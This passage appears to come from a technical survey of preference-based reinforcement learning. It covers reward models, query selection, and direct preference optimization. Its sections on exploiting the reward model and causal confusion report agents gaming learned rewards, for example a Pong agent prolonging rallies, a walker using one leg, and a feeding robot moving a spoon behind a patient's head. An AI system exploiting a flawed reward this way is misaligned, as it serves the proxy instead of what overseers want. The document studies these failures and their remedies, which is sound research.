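PEBBLE's second change is to start with a period of *unsupervised pre-training*, because an untrained robot mostly twitches, and a choice between two clips of twitching reveals little about what the labeler wants. During this period, the robot receives no human feedback and tries to reach states unlike those it has already visited. Its temporary reward is the logarithm of the distance between its current state and the k-th nearest state in the store. When labeling begins, the robot can then show the labeler a varied set of movements.

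With 1,400 answers from a perfect synthetic labeler, PEBBLE matched an off-policy algorithm trained on the true reward on three walking and running tasks. A modernized version of the 2017 method didn't match the same algorithm trained on the true reward, even with more answers than PEBBLE had. PEBBLE also matched training on the true reward on six robot-arm tasks. On the hardest walking task, rescoring stored experience improved performance a lot, and pre-training improved it further. Pre-training also helped the 2017 method on two of the three walking and running tasks.

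Lee and colleagues then acted as labelers themselves, teaching the one-legged robot a backflip with 50 answers and a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200. The 2017 backflip took 900 answers, but this is only a rough comparison because neither team scored its backflips. PEBBLE's efficiency also depends on good labels, and it did poorly in B-Pref when labelers answered noisily or made mistakes.

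### Label budgets in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has tried to learn more from each label in two settings. One is *online* learning, in which the robot acts while the labeler answers, as in PEBBLE. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) added a learned model of how the robot's surroundings respond to its actions. The robot plans by simulating possible futures with this model and favoring those with a high predicted reward or high uncertainty about the reward, the surroundings or the long-run outcome. Once the label budget runs out, the robot stops planning and follows an ordinary policy.

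On ten simulated robot-arm tasks, with synthetic labels and the usual budgets from earlier work, this method had an average success rate of 76% over the course of training. Two methods without planning reached 61% and 62%, and a version that planned without seeking out uncertainty reached 63%. Because these rates are averaged over training, they depend on how quickly a method learns as well as how well it learns. The full method's success rate was still only 30% at hammering a nail and 36% at sweeping an object into a hole. Ignoring uncertainty about the reward lowered the average success rate by less than one percentage point, while ignoring uncertainty about the surroundings lowered it by six, apparently because the robot had more to learn about physics than about what the labeler wanted on these tasks.

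In *offline* learning, the robot learns only from a fixed collection of recorded trajectories, with labels on a few pairs of segments. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) used 100 to 500 labeled pairs per collection. Its baseline, the Preference Transformer, fits a Bradley–Terry reward model. On four collections of hopping and walking, where a score of 100 is roughly an expert's, policies trained on this model's rewards scored between 74 and 110, compared with 78 to 108 for policies trained on the true rewards.

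A few hundred labels thus seem to be enough, but in the same experiments a policy scored well with a poor reward model. On one hopping dataset, the baseline's rewards had a step-by-step correlation of −0.09 with the true rewards, yet the policy trained on them scored 90, against 81 for the one trained on the true rewards. Scores varied widely between runs in both cases. Much of that dataset came from an expert, and offline algorithms usually keep the policy close to the recorded behavior, so a high score there is weak evidence that the reward model captured what people wanted.

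Rajaram and colleagues' method is meant for unreliable labels. It ignores which segments were paired and learns one vector that represents the preferred segments as a group, so a few wrong labels have little effect. The reward at each step is the similarity between that vector and the trajectory so far. The method was tested on six tasks with 0%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the labels reversed. It scored 5.5 points higher than the Preference Transformer on average, and higher in 16 of the 24 combinations of task and error rate. With accurate labels and many expert trajectories, the Bradley–Terry model was sometimes better.

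In this setting too, human labels give slightly worse results than synthetic labels generated by programs. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the two on seven datasets, with an average score of 75.5 for human labels and 78.6 for synthetic ones. Most of the gap came from two datasets of a walking robot, and scores on the other five were nearly the same.

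### Exploiting the reward model

A reward model can be trusted only on behavior similar to what labelers have judged, and reinforcement learning tends to move the policy away from that behavior. If the model overrates an unfamiliar movement, the policy will eventually find that movement and repeat it.

The best-known example comes from the experiment in which Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the start. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. Presumably the early clips showed many lost points and few won ones, so the reward model learned to penalize losing points but not to reward winning them.

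The two-weight reward model has the same flaw. With weights of (0.5, −1), walk A has a return of 0, and so does a robot that stands still, because it covers no distance and never stumbles. The labeler would surely prefer the walk but hasn't been asked to compare the two. If the program now shows the labeler both clips and the labeler picks the walk, the next step changes the weights to (1.5, −0.5), and the predicted probability that the labeler prefers the walk rises to 0.92.

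Christiano and colleagues recommend collecting labels throughout training so that each time the policy finds a new way to exploit the reward model, a labeler sees the resulting clips and can mark them down. Labels can also correct a flawed handwritten reward. Lee and colleagues found that a simulated walker trained on the benchmark's standard reward got the maximum score while using only one leg. They used 200 human answers to teach it to walk on both legs.

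### Crediting the wrong feature

A reward model can also go wrong with plenty of data. If good behavior always comes with some irrelevant feature, the model may learn to reward that feature, a problem called *causal confusion*. Tien, He and colleagues studied this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), using three simulated robot-arm tasks with 52,326 synthetic comparisons each, far more than any person would give.

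| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with the fitted reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The fitted rewards rated the failed policies above the successful ones, so the fault lay with the reward model, not the reinforcement learning algorithm. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun as fast as it could. Faster movement was correlated with slightly higher rewards in the training data, so the reward model gave speed a small bonus, and spinning earned the robot a far larger bonus than the movement in any training clip. In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly every recording. The model rewarded moving the spoon farther back, so the robot moved it past the mouth and behind the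 patient's head.

Accuracy on new pairs didn't reveal any of this, because those pairs came from the same kind of trajectories as the training pairs. In some cases a reward model with 99.5% accuracy led to a worse policy than one with 98.5%. So accuracy on new pairs, the usual check on a fitted reward model, is weak evidence of whether the model is safe to optimize.

Tien and colleagues also looked for what makes the problem worse. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, helped a great deal in the reaching task but not in the feeding task, where the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the model needs. Label noise did a lot of damage, although under 3% of the labels were wrong. Hiding the food from the feeding robot's reward model reduced success from 97% to 4%, as the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward couldn't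 see the food either, yet it succeeded 99% of the time. The reward model evidently needs to observe whatever the labeler cares about, even if the policy can manage without it.

### Remedies

Collecting new preference labels during training helps counter the policy's exploitation of errors in the reward model, but it helped less with causal confusion in a preliminary test by Tien and colleagues. In each round, they took ten new trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the old ones, and retrained the reward model and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward model still predicted preferences accurately, but the policy still performed poorly.

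They also tried to keep the policy close to the recorded behavior. They trained a separate network to distinguish recorded steps from the policy's own, and penalized the policy for steps that looked unfamiliar. Performance got worse because the policy learned to exploit that network's errors too. The network stayed fixed while the policy trained, so other versions of the idea may do better, and deliberate pessimism about unfamiliar behavior has theoretical support in offline learning.

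Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, chose their comparisons more carefully. In some of their small grid worlds, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. Good trajectories end with the agent standing at its goal, so a reward model may learn to reward still water instead of reaching the goal. Their method picks the trajectory whose rank would be most informative and finds its place in a single ranking of all the trajectories so far. A few answers are then enough to label every pair that includes the new trajectory.

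With the same number of comparisons, this method had the highest average return on five of six tasks. On a task that involved crossing lava, its return was 17.7, against 8.7 for the standard method. It gained mostly because the reward model learned the wrong goal in fewer runs. Chen and colleagues ran only five repetitions and describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. Their labels also had little noise, and a wrong answer could put a trajectory in the wrong place and create many wrong labels at once.

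A more direct remedy is to ask labelers why they prefer a clip. In the two-weight example, the remark "because it got farther" would justify changing the weight on distance and leaving the one on stumbles alone. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with neural networks. A language model turns the reason into a vector, and a second network does the same for each clip's trajectory. The method splits each trajectory's vector into a part that points along the reason's vector and a remainder. Training makes the first part account for the preference and, in the stricter of two versions, pushes the remainder to contribute equally to both clips.

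The main test used two cubes, and the robot was supposed to handle the larger one. During training, the larger cube always had the same color within a task, such as red for picking up and blue for pushing. The researchers then swapped the colors. Ordinary reward models trained on camera images from these two tasks chose correctly in only 17% of the swapped picking pairs, so they were mostly following color. With reasons, accuracy rose to 71%. With four training tasks, the ordinary model scored between 53% and 87%, and the model with reasons scored between 96% and 100%. A simpler method, which used the reasons as an extra prediction target, scored between 81% and 97%, so much of the benefit came from having reasons at all. When the networks received exact positions instead of images, the gains with four tasks were small, and accuracy on one task fell.

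Not every answer needs a reason. With reasons for only a quarter of the pairs, accuracy on the swapped picking task (from exact positions) was 78%, compared with 54% for an ordinary model trained on that task alone. But a program supplied all the preferences and reasons, and in the cube tasks the reason was always that the cube was larger, which was always correct. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that people's reasons may be noisier and costly to collect.

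In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) had labelers choose the better drive in each of 350 pairs of simulated off-road drives and tick reasons for their choice, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". They trained a reward model to predict both the choices and the reasons, and added its scores to an existing task reward. They also tested a simple regularization penalty on rewards that are large or that jump from one step to the next. Three annotators later compared the resulting drives without knowing which method had produced them.

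With the larger of two weights on the learned reward, the results were as follows:

| Reward model trained on | Reached the goal safely | Chosen by annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 65% | 23% |
| Preferences and reasons | 68% | 67% |
| Preferences, with regularization | 82% | 82% |
| Preferences and reasons, with regularization | 73% | 80% |

Reasons made the annotators like the drives much more, but regularization helped at least as much and required no extra work from them. With the smaller weight, combining the two gave the highest success rate, 78% compared with 75% for regularization alone, and the annotators liked the results about equally. Nayak and colleagues didn't include a misleading feature like the cubes' color, which is where reasons should help most. For ordinary tasks, regularization is the easier method to try first.

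## Which pairs should the learner ask about?

The simplest way to choose a query is to pick two clips at random from the robot's stored behavior, but this wastes many of the answers. Some pairs are too easy. If the reward model rightly gives one clip a 99% chance of winning, the answer provides only 0.08 bits of information on average. Others are too hard, because the labeler can only guess between two nearly identical strides, and a guess reveals nothing about what they want. Other pairs show behavior the robot no longer produces, such as early twitching, so the answer improves the reward model only where its accuracy has stopped mattering.

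### Disagreement between reward models

Christiano and colleagues' 2017 method chose queries by how much its reward networks disagreed. The program drew a large number of candidate pairs, had each network m predict the winner, and kept the pairs with the highest variance:

$$\text{score}(A,B) = \mathrm{Var}_m\big[\hat P_m(A \succ B)\big]$$

If three networks give clip A a 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 chance of being preferred, the variance of their predictions is 0.11. If all three predict 0.5, or all three predict 0.99, the variance is zero. So in principle the rule skips both pairs that are too close to call and pairs with an obvious winner.

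Choosing pairs on which the ensemble disagrees was disappointing in practice. Christiano and colleagues called the rule a crude approximation and found that it made results worse on some tasks. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that elaborate selection rules have often beaten random choice by only a small margin. One weakness of the rule is that it depends entirely on the ensemble. Networks trained on overlapping answers can make the same prediction about a pair even when none of those answers provides evidence about it, and the program then skips that pair.

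### Expected information gain

With few enough features, a learner can keep a full probability distribution over reward functions instead of a handful of networks. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, did this for rewards that are weighted sums of features. After each answer, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the weights w that made the answer likely. The next query is the pair whose answer should reduce uncertainty about the weights the most:

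$$I(A,B) = H\big(\mathbb{E}_w[P(A \succ B \mid w)]\big) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H\big(P(A \succ B \mid w)\big)\big]$$

Here H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) is the *entropy* of a two-way choice, which is 1 bit for an even chance and 0 for a certainty. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the labeler's uncertainty, averaged over everything the labeler might want. A good question is therefore one that the labeler can answer easily but whose answer the learner can't predict.

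Suppose the learner thinks that the labeler either cares mostly about speed or cares mostly about avoiding stumbles, with equal probability:

| Pair | Chance of picking A if speed matters most | Chance if stumbles matter most | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is faster but stumbles more | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits |
| A and B are nearly identical | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 − 1 = 0 bits |
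| A is better in every way | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 − 0.08 = 0 bits |

An older rule, *volume removal*, lacks the second term. It picks the question whose answer should rule out the most hypotheses, which can lead a household robot to ask whether it should move at 4.9 or 5.1 meters per second. Bıyık and colleagues proved that showing the same trajectory twice is an optimal query under this rule. The rule had worked in earlier studies only because the optimization usually got stuck on some other pair.

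In four simulated tasks, information gain learned the hidden weights faster than volume removal. Simulated labelers also made far fewer mistakes on its questions than on those from volume removal, but only slightly fewer than on random pairs. The researchers then tested both rules with 15 people on simulated driving and tossing tasks and with 12 people on a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in a random order, without knowing which rule had produced each question. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behavior that the robot learned from those questions. The user study didn't include random pairs, so it is stronger evidence that volume removal produces bad questions than that information gain is worth the trouble.

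The same quantity gives a stopping rule. If each question carries a penalty, measured in bits, the robot should stop when no remaining question's expected value exceeds its penalty. Looking further ahead wouldn't help, because answers already received can only lower the expected value of later ones.

Information gain and ensemble variance both measure how much candidate reward functions disagree about a pair, and they will often rank pairs similarly. The larger difference is where the candidates come from. Information gain uses a distribution updated by Bayes' rule, while ensemble variance uses a few neural networks that happened to train differently.

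### Optimal experimental design

Statisticians have long faced a similar problem in deciding which measurements to take. Suppose again that the reward is a weighted sum of features, and let x be the difference between the feature sums of the two clips. The *design matrix* V adds up the differences compared so far:

$$V = \lambda I + \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$$

The small term λI keeps the matrix invertible at the start. The weights that remain plausible form an ellipsoid (an ellipse if there are two features) around the current estimate, with volume proportional to 1/√det V. A *D-optimal design* chooses the comparisons that maximize det V.

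Take the walking robot with two features, distance in meters and number of stumbles. Let λ be 1, and suppose the labeler has compared four pairs that each differed by one meter and no stumbles. Then V has 5 and 1 on its diagonal and a determinant of 5. A new comparison multiplies the determinant by 1 + xᵀV⁻¹x:

| New pair | x | New determinant |
|---|---|---|
| A goes 2 meters farther, same stumbles | (2, 0) | 9 |
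| Same distance, A stumbles once more | (0, 1) | 10 |
| A goes 2 meters farther and stumbles once more | (2, 1) | 14 |

The learner gains more from asking about two trajectories that differ by a single stumble than about two that differ by two meters of distance, because the labeler has already compared distances four times. The best pair makes the labeler choose between a trajectory that goes farther and one with fewer stumbles.

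However, the determinant doesn't account for how predictable the answer is. A pair in which A goes 2 meters farther and stumbles once *less* also scores 14, although nearly everyone would pick A. Lengthening a difference vector also always raises its score, even though a larger difference usually makes the answer more obvious. Weighting each term by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of picking A, would correct this, but then V depends on the estimated reward and is harder to keep up to date.

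### Asking about current behavior

These rules are all meant to improve the reward model as a whole. Hu and colleagues argue that this is the wrong aim when the robot uses only a small part of the model. They ran PEBBLE on a task in which a point has to cross a square to reach a goal, with a budget of eight answers. Whether PEBBLE chose pairs at random or by disagreement, the pairs usually came from places the current policy no longer visited. The researchers call this *query-policy misalignment*.

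QPA chooses pairs at random from the robot's most recent trajectories, the last ten on most tasks. This change alone improved PEBBLE considerably on three walking and running tasks. Drawing 20% or 50% of the queries from older behavior made the results worse. QPA also trains the policy more heavily on recent experience and cuts each labeled clip into many shorter ones. With 100 synthetic answers on a two-legged walking task, QPA had an average return of 803, compared with 389 for PEBBLE with disagreement-based selection and 949 for training on the true reward. With 1,000 answers on a four-legged walking task, the average returns were 670, 491 and 925, though the five runs varied a great deal.

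This doesn't explain why choosing pairs by disagreement did badly in 2017. As Hu and colleagues note, on-policy methods like the 2017 one already take their clips from the current policy, so the ensemble is a more likely cause.

Hu and colleagues also give a bound that supports their approach. If the reward model's average error is at most ε on the steps that the current policy takes, the estimate of that policy's long-run value is off by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The bound covers only the current policy, so it doesn't guarantee that a better policy would score higher under the reward model.

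### Producing behavior worth comparing

No selection rule can find a good question if the robot has only done uninteresting things. If the robot always shuffles, for example, the labeler will never see it take a proper stride. So the learner has to explore, preferably by trying behaviors that could reduce its uncertainty about what the labeler wants.

*Thompson sampling* is an old and simple way to choose pairs. The learner draws a reward function at random from its current distribution, then acts as if that function were correct. For example, one draw might penalize stumbling heavily and produce a slow, careful walk, while the next barely penalizes it and produces a fast, clumsy one. Comparing the two walks then reduces the learner's uncertainty about how heavily to penalize stumbling. As answers accumulate, the draws become more alike and the robot's walk varies less.

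Thompson sampling needs a distribution over reward functions to draw from, and with neural networks the usual substitute is an ensemble. *PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) found ensembles to be a poor substitute. In a navigation task, the networks learned much the same reward function, and policies trained on them took overlapping routes. On simulated walking tasks, Thompson sampling with an ensemble did about as well as QPA, which doesn't represent uncertainty about the reward.

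PB² forces the policies to differ. It trains a population of three policies on one shared reward model. The first simply maximizes the predicted reward. The others earn a bonus for visiting states that give away which policy is acting:

$$\hat r(s,a) + \lambda \log q(i \mid s)$$

Here q is a network that predicts from state s which policy produced it, i is the policy's number, and λ sets the size of the bonus. A policy gets the bonus only while its predicted return is at least 90% of the first policy's, so it can't earn the bonus by differing only in how badly it performs. The labeler compares clips from across the population of policies.

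Driss and colleagues tested this with very small budgets of synthetic answers on two navigation tasks. Higher returns are better, and each figure is an average of five runs:

| Task | Answers | PB² | QPA | PEBBLE | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open square | 4 | −211 | −406 | −324 | −321 |
| | 6 | −141 | −285 | −156 | −168 |
| | 8 | −179 | −235 | −196 | −214 |
| | 10 | −127 | −112 | −165 | −116 |
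| Maze | 8 | 19 | 31 | 33 | 30 |
| | 12 | 85 | 64 | 81 | 73 |
| | 16 | 132 | 116 | 91 | 118 |
| | 20 | 146 | 111 | 98 | 107 |

PB² did best in six of the eight rows and worst in one. The spread between runs was often larger than the gap between methods, so individual rows are weak evidence. One run illustrates how diversity can help. After 20 answers, QPA was still in a mediocre region that the first four answers had made look good, while PB² had moved out of it.

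*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) looks for pairs of clips that people should find easy to tell apart. It first keeps the 30% of candidate pairs in which the robot's gripper moves around the most, then chooses those whose two clips have the least similar main directions of motion, measured by the cosine between them. The directions come from principal component analysis, which finds a line but not which way the gripper moved along it, so the measure can't reliably tell pushing from pulling. *SENIOR* also gives the robot a temporary bonus reward for reaching states that are common in the preference data but rare in its own experience.

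On six simulated robot-arm tasks, with 250 or 1,000 answers each, SENIOR averaged a success rate of 86% when built on PEBBLE, compared with 53% for PEBBLE alone. SENIOR reached 97% when built on Meta-Reward-Net, which also adjusts the reward model according to how well the robot's value estimates fit the labels. Meta-Reward-Net alone reached 54%. QPA reached 53%. RUNE, a method that rewards the robot for going where its reward networks disagree, reached 60% on PEBBLE and 70% on Meta-Reward-Net. Ni and colleagues then transferred policies to a real arm, where SENIOR's policy opened a door in 85% of 20 attempts and the next best policy in 55%.

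These gains are large, but a program that never makes mistakes answered the questions. Easier questions can't have made its answers more accurate, so the gains must come from something else, such as clips that contain more of the task. No one has tested whether people find the questions easier.

UBP2, the planning method that favors uncertain futures, explores with every action until its label budget runs out. Its lead over RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net on ten robot-arm tasks, with budgets of 500 to 10,000 labels, came partly from how it chose queries. When Nabail and colleagues turned off its selection rule, average success fell from 76% to 69%, a larger drop than when they ignored any one kind of uncertainty.

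That rule scores each pair by the average predicted chance that the first clip wins, plus the standard deviation of the predictions across the ensemble. If every network gives the first clip a 99% chance, the score is 0.99. If they give it 90%, 50% and 10%, the score is only about 0.83, so the obvious pair ranks above the contested one. Nabail and colleagues describe the rule as favoring high predicted reward, but a clip can be near-certain to win just because the other one is terrible. It's hard to see why the rule works, but it beat disagreement-based selection on the harder tasks they tried.

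### Random exploration with batches of queries

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) combines Thompson sampling with experimental design and proves a guarantee for the resulting method. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, that labelers follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy for any weights.

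Their basic algorithm asks one question per round, comparing a trajectory from the newest policy with one from the policy before it. The improved version saves up its questions:

1. The learner draws weights from a Gaussian distribution centered on the current estimate ŵ, with covariance proportional to V⁻¹, and trains a policy on them.
2. It runs this policy and a fixed comparison policy, which is nearly optimal for ŵ itself. It stores the two trajectories without asking about them.
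3. It adds the pair's xxᵀ to a second matrix W, as if the labeler had answered. It repeats these steps until the determinant of W has grown by a set factor, which was two in the experiments.
4. It then goes back through the stored pairs and repeatedly picks the one that raises the determinant of V the most. It can pick the same pair more than once. It stops when V's determinant reaches W's, or when it has picked about as many pairs as the batch contains.
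5. Labelers answer the chosen queries, all at the same time if there are enough people. The learner refits ŵ by maximum likelihood, trains a new comparison policy, and starts the next batch.

In the walking example, V had 5 and 1 on its diagonal, so the draws in the first step would vary more than twice as much in the weight on stumbles as in the weight on distance. The robot would mostly try policies that differ in how strongly they avoid stumbling. The fourth step needs fewer answers because a few well-chosen pairs can raise the determinant as much as the whole batch would.

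The guarantee concerns *regret*, which is how far the two policies in each round fall short of the best possible return, averaged over the two and added up over T rounds. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\kappa\, d^3\, T \,\log^3(dT/\delta)}$$

Apart from the logarithm, this bound on the total shortfall grows with the square root of T, so four times as many rounds halve the bound on the average shortfall. Learning from comparisons makes the bound larger through the factor κ, which is the largest possible value of 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the chance of picking one trajectory over another. κ is therefore huge if some pairs have one trajectory that is almost always picked. For a difference in returns of 8, it is about 3,000. The number of labeling sessions grows only with the logarithm of T.

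The theorem doesn't guarantee fewer answers. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues acknowledge that, in the worst case, any algorithm with regret of order √T needs a number of queries proportional to T. The savings in their experiments therefore depend on the problem being easier than the worst case. They tested the algorithm on balancing a pole on a simulated cart, with synthetic labels and ten runs. The basic version, the batched version and the batched version with design-based selection all did about as well as training on the true reward. The basic version used at most 150 answers, and design-based selection needed significantly fewer. But this is one of the easiest control tasks, and the algorithm trains a policy in every round, which would take a lot of computation on a harder task.

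### Cost, parallel labeling and noisy answers

Choosing pairs at random from recent behavior takes almost no computation and needs only one reward network. Choosing by disagreement requires several reward networks, and PB² requires several policies. Information gain is practical to compute when the reward depends on a few features, though Bıyık and colleagues' program still searched 500,000 candidate pairs. With a neural reward model, the hard part is getting a trustworthy distribution over reward functions.

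Experimental design has a clear advantage when pairs are labeled in parallel. The matrix V depends on which pairs the learner asks about but not on the answers, so the program can plan a whole batch in advance. Once it has picked one pair, similar pairs lose value, which keeps the batch varied. Information gain in its basic form needs each answer before the next question can be chosen, and the ten highest-scoring pairs at any moment may be nearly identical. Bıyık and colleagues note that existing batch techniques can be added to it. Deep-learning methods already send queries in groups, between 10 and 100 at a time in Hu and colleagues' experiments, but without any guarantee.

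Labeling errors affect the selection rules differently. Choosing pairs by information gain avoids near-ties, where Bradley–Terry labelers make most of their mistakes, but it can't avoid random slips such as pressing the wrong key. Choosing clips from recent behavior often produces near-ties, because clips from one policy tend to look alike. Driss and colleagues tested the effect of near-ties with a labeler who answers at random whenever two returns are within 10% of each other. On a two-legged walking task, PB² had a return of about 750, compared with 400 for QPA, although the two were about equal with a perfect labeler. Easily distinguished clips don't protect against errors unrelated to difficulty. When Ni and colleagues made 10% of the answers wrong, their selection rule performed much worse.

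For a reward with a handful of known features, choosing pairs by information gain is the best-supported method, because it has been tested with people answering the questions. For neural reward models, drawing pairs from the learner's recent behavior is a sensible default, with some added diversity if the labeler struggles to tell the clips apart.

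## Can a policy be learned without a reward model?

A reward model is only a means of learning a policy. Someone has to train it, keep it accurate as the robot's behavior changes, and stop the policy from exploiting its errors. Direct methods skip the reward model and update the policy from the comparisons themselves. Several of them still define a reward implicitly, through the policy's probabilities.

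### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known direct method in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They wanted to tune a language model on human comparisons without reinforcement learning, which they considered complex and often unstable. A language model is a policy whose state s is the prompt and whose action a is the whole reply. Their derivation holds for any single choice, so s could also be a junction in a corridor and a could be the route that a robot takes.

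It starts from a goal that was already standard for language models. The policy should earn a high reward but pay a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy* π_ref, usually the policy as it was before tuning:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\, r(s,a) - \alpha \log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} \Big]$$

The number α is the strength of the penalty, which keeps the policy close to the kind of behavior that labelers have judged. Most papers on this method call this number β, but here β already stands for the labeler's consistency.

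This problem has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference policy's probability for each action and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\, e^{r(s,a)/\alpha}$$

Z(s) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it means summing over every possible action, which is hopeless when an action is a paragraph of text. But the formula also works in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

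$$r(s,a) = \alpha \log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} + \alpha \log Z(s)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Since both actions start from the same state, the unknown term α log Z(s) is the same for both and cancels:

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi^*(b\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid s)}$$

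The formula no longer contains the reward. The learner replaces π\* with its own policy and adjusts that policy to make the labeler's choices as probable as possible, using the same cross-entropy loss that would otherwise train a reward model.

Suppose the penalty strength is 0.1 and the reference policy takes the left and right routes equally often, while the current policy takes the left one 73% of the time. The current policy's log-ratios are log(0.73/0.5) = 0.38 for left and log(0.27/0.5) = −0.62 for right, a difference of 1. Multiplying this difference by the penalty strength gives 0.1, which the logistic function turns into a predicted preference of 0.525 for left. If the labeler picks the left route, the gradient step makes left more probable and right less so, in proportion to 0.1 × (1 − 0.525). The factor 1 − P̂ makes surprising answers count for more, as it did in the two-weight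 reward model. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this factor.

This method can turn a moderate preference into a near-certain choice. With the same numbers, if labelers pick the left route 73% of the time, the difference in reward is 1, so the log-ratios must differ by 10, and the best policy takes the left route 99.995% of the time. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the loss has no separate penalty term, because the reference policy inside it already limits how far the learned policy moves. But this limit depends on labelers sometimes disagreeing. If every answer favors left, the loss keeps falling as the difference in log-ratios grows, and that growth stops only when training ends.

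The method has no reward network, but it still has a reward, which is α times the log-ratio. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent every reward function, up to differences that don't affect Bradley–Terry preference probabilities. The method therefore still assumes that a single score explains the preferences, an assumption that self-play methods drop.

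The original tests of direct preference optimization were all on text, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. One test used a program's rating of how positive a film review was as the true reward. At the same distance from the reference policy, the method earned more reward than PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, whether PPO used a fitted reward model or the true reward. In another test, people preferred the method's summaries of forum posts to PPO's 58% of the time.

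### Where the cancellation fails

A robot makes hundreds of choices in a row. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) extended the derivation to such sequences, treating each word of a reply as a separate action. The return of a trajectory then equals V\*(s₀) plus α times the sum of its actions' log-ratios, where V\*(s₀) is the best value attainable from the starting state once the penalty is included. If both trajectories start in the same state, V\*(s₀) cancels just as Z(s) did.

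The result depends on deterministic transitions. They hold for text, where the next state is always the old text plus the new word, but not for a robot whose foot may slip. With random transitions, an extra term remains:

$$R = V^*(s_0) + \sum_t \alpha\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} + \sum_t \Big(V^*(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{t+1})\big]\Big)$$

The last sum measures luck, meaning how much better each new state was than the robot could have expected. Suppose a robot takes the same step from the same posture twice, and its foot holds once and slips once. The actions are identical, so their log-ratios are too, and the method predicts that either attempt is equally likely to be preferred, whatever the policy. But anyone would prefer the attempt in which the robot stayed upright. If the two attempts continue, training will credit the later actions in the preferred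 attempt for that good luck.

Short segments cause another difficulty even without randomness. They usually start in different postures and stop before the episode ends, so the values of their starting and final states don't cancel when two segments are compared. The log-ratios add up to a segment's total advantage, which already includes those values, so the values don't have to cancel if labelers compare advantages instead of returns.

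### Contrastive preference learning

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, had already built a method for robots on this relationship. They assume the advantage-based choice model, in which people judge how close each action came to the best one available. Instead of penalizing departures from a reference policy, they give the policy a bonus for randomness, again with strength α. The best policy then satisfies a simple equation:

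$$Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) = \alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$$

The left side is the advantage, which the choice model needs, and the right side is something the policy already computes. For a pair in which the labeler preferred segment A to segment B, the loss is therefore

$$\text{loss} = -\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(G(A)-G(B))}}, \qquad G(A) = \alpha\sum_{t\in A}\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

The full version discounts later steps, but Hejna and colleagues set the discount factor to 1 in their experiments with the method. Training is ordinary supervised learning on recorded segments and needs no simulator or estimate of future value. In the robot-arm experiments, the policy outputs one preferred action with a fixed spread around it, so log π is minus the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. Training therefore moves the policy toward the actions in preferred segments and away from those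 in rejected segments.

This approach solves two earlier problems. Random transitions do no harm, because an advantage measures an action's expected result rather than its actual one. The unknown additive constant also disappears, because a policy's probabilities must sum to one. Hejna and colleagues prove that the method would recover the optimal policy given unlimited answers from a labeler who follows the advantage-based model. They also show that α log π is always the optimal advantage for some reward function, so this method also has an implicit reward. Direct preference optimization is the special case in which each segment is one step long, both segments start in the same state, and the reference-policy penalty replaces the bonus.

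However, contrastive preference learning can learn the wrong policy if people compare returns. In the earlier corridor example, a labeler who added up rewards would usually prefer walking away from the door over crossing the carpet toward it, so the method would make those backward steps more probable. A reward model fitted to the same answers would learn that carpet has a lower reward than bare floor. If it also got the zero point right, reinforcement learning could still produce a policy that crosses the carpet to the door.

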